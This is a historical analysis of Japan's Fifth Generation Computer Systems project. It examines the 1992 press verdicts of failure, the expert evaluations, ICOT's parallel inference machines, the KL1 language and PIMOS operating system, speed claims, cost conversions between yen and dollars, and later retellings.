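Fuchi had said something very similar in his keynote speech that week, but with a different meaning. In the English text of the speech, he attributed the early criticism to a "false impression" that the project was trying to do the impossible. He then described present-day critics as "claiming that the project has failed" because it had not reached those grand goals, and later said he believed it had succeeded. If the caption came from this passage, someone turned the critics' opinion into Fuchi's own, perhaps while translating or shortening it. Or he may have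 put it differently in conversation with Pollack.

Fuchi's account was a little too convenient. He told the conference that reporters had turned the "dreams and concepts" of 1981 into sensational news, and that the plans had become much more modest by the time work started. He said the project had already dropped translation and much of the work on recognising speech and images. But in 1984, two years after the launch, he had told Pollack about budget cuts to speech, vision and translation. It is hard to see how the government could have cut work that the project had already dropped. More likely, the goals shrank over several years and ICOT was slower to tell the public than Fuchi remembered.

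He was more candid about the original committee. He recalled a saying that a horse designed by a committee turns out to be a camel, and said the committee's enthusiasm had given the plan some extra humps.

#### The lesson about government

Americans were then arguing about whether their government should help companies compete. Pollack used the project as a reminder that even the highly regarded MITI could wrongly predict which technologies would matter. Its choice had seemed wise in 1982, but the computer industry had since moved in another direction. Japan's ability to stick with a long-term plan, usually considered a strength, had become a liability.

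Feigenbaum, McCorduck and others who wanted the American government to do more had cited Japan's ambition as a reason. Those who wanted it to do less could now cite the project's disappointing results. Both arguments were weak, since one unusual research project cannot show whether governments are good at choosing technologies. Pollack wrote only that MITI could be wrong, a more modest claim than Mead had made in 1989.

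The criticism about persistence also fits poorly with Pollack's 1984 report that the project had given up several of its goals after two years. But the project had kept its commitment to logic programming, so the criticism holds for its technical approach.

Pollack suggested that Japan might be repeating the mistake with high-definition television. Japan had spent two decades developing an analog system, which was reaching the market just as some engineers expected digital television to make it obsolete, as it later did. The comparison illustrates the danger of committing early to one technology, but it works less well for the consequences of being wrong. A broadcaster with an obsolete standard has transmitters and receivers to replace, whereas ICOT had built prototypes and had no customers.

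Pollack ended with points in the project's favour, which the headline did not mention. Japanese executives told him that such programmes could be valuable even if they yielded no useful products, and this one had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. MITI was already starting another programme, called Real World Computing.

Most of the story's argument depends on eight claims that can be checked:

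1. Japan started the project to seize the lead in computer technology.
2. The project missed many of its goals.
3. It did not produce technology that Japanese computer companies wanted.
4. It cost $400 million.
5. Giving the software to foreigners was a break with the project's original attitude.
6. American companies founded the research consortium MCC in response to Japan, and the Pentagon started its programme on intelligent machines partly for the same reason.
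7. By 1992 the computer industry was moving in a different direction from the project.
8. The project trained hundreds or thousands of engineers.

### Other verdicts in 1992

Other publications were at least as harsh. Tech Monitor reported that MITI had ended the project that week after ten years and $400 million, "admitting that the effort had failed" to produce computers that reason as people do. Most of the companies had built one-off prototypes and had not put them into production. Tech Monitor added, citing the Washington Post, that the free software would have little value unless somebody paid to convert it for machines on the market.

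The item carelessly called ICOT the "Institute for Computers of Tomorrow" and dated the project's end about nine months too early. It also relied partly on another newspaper, so its agreement with Pollack adds little independent evidence. But its warning about the software was sound, and more useful than Pollack's remark about foreigners. According to Shapiro, specialists who supported the project also thought that tying the software to ICOT's own machines had reduced its influence.

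Those specialists had gathered at a workshop during the conference to evaluate the project, and most of them praised it. On 16 June, Philip Treleaven of University College London called the project a "major success" in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven, 1992). Rick Stevens of Argonne thought Japan alone had been willing to take the risk, and in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* he hoped that "international criticism" would not make it give up risky projects (Stevens, 1992). Overbeek, whom the Los Angeles Times had quoted in 1989, also took part, and wrote in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that he had admired the project's vision for years (Overbeek, 1992).

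ICOT had invited Overbeek and Shapiro, and many of the speakers worked in logic programming themselves. Shapiro openly called his colleagues the "Logic Programming Mafia" and compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, whom the speakers wanted to persuade to keep ICOT open. He also proposed that ICOT give about 50 research groups around the world 10 million yen a year each to use its software, and researchers in his own field would have been obvious candidates for the money.

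Shapiro's judgment of the results is more persuasive because he conceded a good deal. He thought ICOT had reached its technical goals, but he had hoped that by 1992 it would have shown beyond doubt that logic programming was the better approach, and that commercial uses would be well under way. Neither had happened. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications, but more on ICOT's decision to develop them without people who needed them. He and Pollack largely agreed about the commercial results.

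Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) later defended the project in *Japan's technology policy* and rejected commercial success as a test of it. They wrote that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness had never been the goal, and that the government had paid for basic research to benefit the international community. This fits what Fuchi had told interviewers since 1984. But the government had also counted on money from companies, which do not usually spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research unless they expect to use it.

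The workshop's reports had far fewer readers than the New York Times. In August 1993 Dave Griffith, who worked in computing at the University of Chicago, told a Usenet group that the project had been "money down a rat-hole". He called it "just about the perfect thing to point to" when someone argued that the government should direct computer science research. He listed speech recognition among the uses the project had especially aimed at, though Pollack had reported nine years earlier that ICOT had cut back its work on it.

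## What ICOT built, compared with the stories

When Griffith called the project money down a rat-hole in 1993, ICOT had five parallel inference machines, a programming language designed for them and an operating system written in that language. Very few people outside the project used them.

### The machines

The planners had promised a single prototype with about a thousand processors. ICOT and its member companies instead built five smaller models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), so that they could compare ways of connecting processors. The specification sheet *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives the largest size of each:

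| Model | Processors | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of eight, in a hypercube |
| PIM/m | 256 | a flat grid |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of eight, through a central switch |
| PIM/k | 16 | one cluster with layered fast memory |
| PIM/i | 16 | two clusters of eight |

The eight processors in a cluster shared one memory, and clusters exchanged messages over a network. In PIM/p, each cluster had direct links to six others, so a message could reach any of the 64 clusters in at most six steps. PIM/m connected its 256 processors in a square grid, where a message between opposite corners needed 30 steps. But PIM/m could run the software ICOT had already written for Multi-PSI, its parallel machine of the 1980s.

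The five models had 1,056 processors in total, and the largest had 512. Tärnlund wrote in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the design could grow beyond a thousand, but this was still a prediction.

### KL1 and PIMOS

ICOT programmed these machines in KL1 (Kernel Language 1), not Prolog. Kahaner relayed Furukawa's explanation that Prolog could not describe several activities going on at once. The researchers studied languages by Shapiro and by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory that could do this. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of KL1.

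A KL1 rule begins with a test, known as its guard. The computer carries out the first rule whose guard succeeds and drops the alternatives for good, a method that Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, describe under its usual name, committed choice. Two rules are enough to find the larger of two numbers:

- The larger of x and y is x, **provided that** x is at least y.
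- The larger of x and y is y, **provided that** y is at least x.

To find the largest of 3, 8, 5 and 6, a programmer can write three tasks. The larger of 3 and 8 is p, the larger of 5 and 6 is q, and the larger of p and q is the answer. All three can start at once:

1. One processor compares 3 with 8 while another compares 5 with 6.
2. A third processor has the last task. It cannot test either guard until it knows p and q, so it waits.
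3. The values 8 and 6 arrive. The guard of the first rule succeeds, the processor drops the other rule, and the answer is 8.

The programmer never has to state the order of tasks, because each task runs as soon as it has its data. With 1,024 numbers, a single processor makes 1,023 comparisons one after another. If messages took no time, 512 processors could finish in ten rounds.

In exchange, ICOT gave up automatic search. When Prolog looks for Yumi's grandparent and reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries someone else. KL1 never goes back, so a programmer who wants a search has to write it out. Kowalski had expected following several alternatives at once to be the easiest way to use many processors, but most later work on running Prolog that way took place outside Japan. Körner and colleagues think the change removed an essential part of Prolog's elegance and usefulness, and arguably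 reduced the project's impact. Furukawa considered Guarded Horn Clauses the project's most important achievement. Once the language was settled, one group could design hardware for it while another wrote software.

The operating system, PIMOS, contained about 133,000 lines of KL1, according to Bibel. Many computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for writing operating systems. An operating system has to keep track of things that change, such as which programs are running, whereas a statement in logic is either true or false. Bibel thought PIMOS had proved them wrong, although he conceded that KL1 was not a purely logical language. Shapiro reported that speakers at the 1992 workshop singled out PIMOS and Guarded Horn Clauses for praise. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long term, and some called the large investment in it a mistake.

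### Speed

ICOT's 1992 demonstration sheets, *Parallel Inference System*, gave a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second for one processor of PIM/p or PIM/m, and about 250 million for a full PIM/p. That is about 488,000 steps a second for each of its 512 processors, so the total looks like one processor's speed multiplied by 512. The test program, append, only joins two lists. A program whose processors had to wait for one another would run more slowly.

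The evaluators used lower figures. Stickel wrote in *Report on ICOT* (1992) that ICOT had reached its goal of 100 million LIPS, and Bibel wrote the same. Feigenbaum, whose 1983 book had spread the alarm, later assessed the results with colleagues, and they gave a measured speed of 150 million. Tärnlund also put a PIM at about 100 million but cautioned that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". He did not explain the difference, but a step in KL1 may take less work than a step in Prolog because KL1 does not have to prepare to backtrack.

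ICOT therefore reached the bottom of its target range of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, as McCarthy had expected. At 100 million LIPS, a PIM was 2,500 times as fast as the best Prolog system of 1981. Each processor was about 7 to 15 times as fast as that system, and the rest of the gain came from using hundreds of them. Furukawa expected later technology to fit a machine with 1 billion LIPS into one large cabinet.

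In 1984 the visitors from Waterloo saw an experiment in which programs could keep only four to six processors busy. Bibel later reported several programs whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, which answers the most serious doubt. The machine shared out work automatically within a cluster, but programmers often had to decide which processor did what across the whole machine. Gallaire warned in *Report on FGCS Project* that this could hold back large applications unless ICOT automated it.

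### Four claims in the press

In 1983 the Washington Post wrote of Japanese efforts to leapfrog American technology. Four years later a panel of American experts examined the project. Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989) summarised the panel's findings. The panel praised ICOT's "superb software engineering design work" but worried about its dependence on logic programming. ICOT was neglecting neural networks and other promising approaches.

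By 1992 ICOT probably did lead the world in parallel inference machines. *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, a page in the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum, still describes PIM as the fastest and largest computer of its kind. But few others were trying to build one. Stickel wrote that interest in processors designed for a single language had already peaked. Japan had overtaken the United States in a small specialty, and American computer companies lost no business because of it.

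The claim about a machine that talks and thinks was wrong about talking, since the project had cut most of its speech research by 1984. Whether the machines could think depends on what counts as thinking. ICOT had programs that proved theorems, reasoned about legal cases, analysed genetic data, processed written language and helped engineers with design. Gallaire thought the theorem provers went beyond the state of the art. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, was less impressed and thought researchers elsewhere had done similar things on ordinary computers. The programs worked on narrow problems and came nowhere near the human-level intelligence Moto-oka had talked about in 1981.

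Pollack wrote in 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals, which was true of the grand aims. Gallaire, who had never believed in the "grand plan", agreed that the benefits to society were well below what some people had expected. ICOT did much better on its engineering plan. It met the speed target and finished the software, though its largest machine had half the planned processors. Bibel thought ICOT had reached all its core milestones. JIPDEC's Yamadori, who described the project from MITI's viewpoint, was less enthusiastic than many of the foreign guests and wrote that it had met its objectives "to a certain extent".

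Pollack's remark that the computer industry did not want the technology has the strongest support. According to Cusumano, the companies contributed no money, and only Mitsubishi, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm. Many Japanese laboratories had one of Mitsubishi's single-processor inference machines by 1989, but few researchers outside ICOT projects seemed to use them. Fujitsu developed a Prolog tool that helped programmers find pieces of software to reuse, but its market was unclear.

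Feigenbaum and colleagues blamed the companies' disenchantment on a lack of applications that customers found useful and on a language outside the mainstream. Stickel blamed the special processors. A company that designs a chip for one language has few buyers from whom to recover the cost, while the maker of an ordinary chip sells huge numbers and can spend the income on developing faster ones. Ordinary chips eventually catch up, even at work they are poorly suited to. Gallaire was disappointed that manufacturers had lent ICOT their engineers but gained no direct benefit for their own computers.

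### The cost in yen and dollars

Ishikawa put the project's final total at 54.15 billion yen, little more than half of the roughly 100 billion that MITI had proposed. A reader comparing the dollar figures in the press would instead conclude that Japan had paid for nearly the whole plan, because early reports gave the government's budget as about $450 million and Pollack's 1992 story said that the government had spent $400 million.

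The yen had risen. The original 100 billion yen equals $450 million at 222 yen to the dollar, close to the average market rate for 1981, which was about 220. Ishikawa's dollar total implies 130, and the average for 1992 was about 127. The amounts convert as follows:

| | At 222 yen to the dollar | At 130 yen to the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion yen proposed | $450 million | $769 million |
| 54.15 billion yen spent | $244 million | $417 million |

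The press converted the proposed budget to dollars at the old exchange rate, giving $450 million, and the actual spending at the new one, giving about $400 million. At any single rate, spending fell 46 percent short of the proposal. ICOT paid its researchers and most of its suppliers in Japan, so yen are the better measure of what it could afford.

The $400 million is also more than the money was worth in dollars when Japan spent it. The first three years cost about 8 billion yen, which is $62 million at Ishikawa's rate but only about $35 million at the rate implied by Ahl's 1984 figures.

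It is less clear who failed to pay. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described the $450 million as government money, with more to come from industry. Cusumano wrote that MITI's proposal had included contributions from companies, which never arrived. If he was right, the government paid roughly what it had intended and industry caused the gap. But Fuchi's remarks about budget cuts in 1984 suggest that the government had also trimmed its share.

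The Los Angeles Times called the project a "multibillion-dollar effort," an overstatement that exchange rates cannot explain. A book from the National Academies Press put ICOT's budget for one year in the late 1980s at $40 million. At that rate, ICOT would have needed 50 years to spend $2 billion.

### Free software, 1992 to 1995

MITI gave the software away in 1992, but the large programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. ICOT offered a version of KL1 for computers running UNIX, the operating system common in universities, but Furukawa thought it suitable only for learning the language. Gallaire doubted that many people would accept the software, because its parts were so tightly connected that it was hard to take only one.

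The government therefore paid for two more years, from April 1993 to March 1995, to move KL1 and PIMOS to UNIX computers. ICOT planned a version ten times as fast as the old one for September 1993, and another for parallel computers in 1994. In December 1994, *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa 1994) compared the PIMs with KLIC, the new UNIX version of KL1. When KLIC used several computers together, its speed depended entirely on PVM, a separate program that passed messages between them. But people could now run KL1 programs properly without an inference machine, about two and a half years after the final conference.

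Michard had suggested judging the success of the follow-on work by counting outside users. He thought that with steady support ICOT's software might repeat the success of UNIX within five to ten years, but it did not come close.

### Specialists and historians

Many evaluators had an interest in the project's success. Clark (1992) acknowledged his own in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, since he had helped to invent committed choice. Bibel admitted that he might be biased. Gallaire had set up a similar laboratory for three European computer companies. Michard's opinion is especially useful because he worked outside the field and had never dealt with ICOT's researchers before the conference. He agreed with the enthusiasts about the machine, the language and PIMOS, but shared Shapiro's view that the applications had not shown why anyone needed them.

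Thirty years after the 1992 workshop, Körner and colleagues made a broader case for the project's success. They listed results in parallel machines, databases and automated reasoning, as well as a generation of Japanese researchers trained in fields the country had neglected. They thought the work that the project accelerated elsewhere mattered most. Some of that work was in their own field, and several of them develop Prolog systems. It is also hard to know how much of the work would have happened without the project.

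In *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs* (2009), Carl Hewitt, who developed a rival approach to programming, disputed a basic idea behind logic programming, Kowalski's claim that deduction can account for all computation. Suppose two people send documents to the same printer at the same moment. One document arrives first, but nobody can deduce which from the program's facts and rules. Hewitt concluded that logic alone cannot carry out every computation.

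This does not show that ICOT's machines failed, because KL1 can deal with the printer by committing to whichever message it can handle first. But ordinary logic has no such commitment step, so PIMOS is weaker evidence for a computer based purely on logic than Bibel suggested. The companies' refusal to adopt the machines is stronger evidence of failure, at least for anyone who expected products.

Odagiri and colleagues found in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997) that the most important benefit of companies lending staff to ICOT was the spread of new knowledge. Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, and a temporary institute let them work together without leaving their companies. But Cusumano had noted in 1989 that, because everyone worked on the same targets in a common laboratory, no company could easily use the project's money for its own research or get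 ahead of the others. This arrangement made ICOT good at training people but gave companies little reason to fund it. Odagiri and colleagues doubted that ICOT could be a model for later projects.

The historian Colin Garvey asked in the Pacific Historical Review why people remembered the project as a failure if it had never planned commercial products. He wrote that American experts had presented an open project, free of military influence and the profit motive, as an economic threat. Governments believed them and started programmes of their own. He linked the project's changing reputation to a wider move from state-funded science to research run by private companies. That move helps to explain why critics judged the project by commercial standards, although those standards had some relevance because the project had asked companies for money.

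Garvey himself later described the 1981 announcement as the start of a global arms race in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), where he looked for lessons for the United States and China.

### Recent retellings

Later accounts that call the project a failure have also introduced new errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a British white paper (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018), says that Japan stopped funding the project because it had not achieved its goals. In fact, the government funded it for the planned ten years, added an eleventh, and then paid for the follow-on work.

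A recent article in Tokyo Weekender, an English-language magazine, is more favorable. It says the project failed to deliver artificial intelligence but the money was not wasted, and it lists 382 patents and 100 free software packages. It also gives the project some credit for the parallel processing in today's phones and search engines, though it names no product that used ICOT's designs. Tokyo Weekender speculates that success would have brought artificial intelligence 30 years earlier, but notes that ICOT's machines worked nothing like today's language models. Like the 1992 coverage, the article treats the project as a failure, and it explains the project partly as an attempt to break IBM's hold on computing.

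The idea of a race has survived even in accounts that don't mention failure. Donahue, at the University of Tokyo, describes the project in *The Next Generation Computer* as a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry. *Japan's Long Return to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that Japan wanted an "epoch-making computer" to surpass Europe and the United States. Yamadori used the same phrase in 1993, but he meant a computer that would break with earlier theory and technology.
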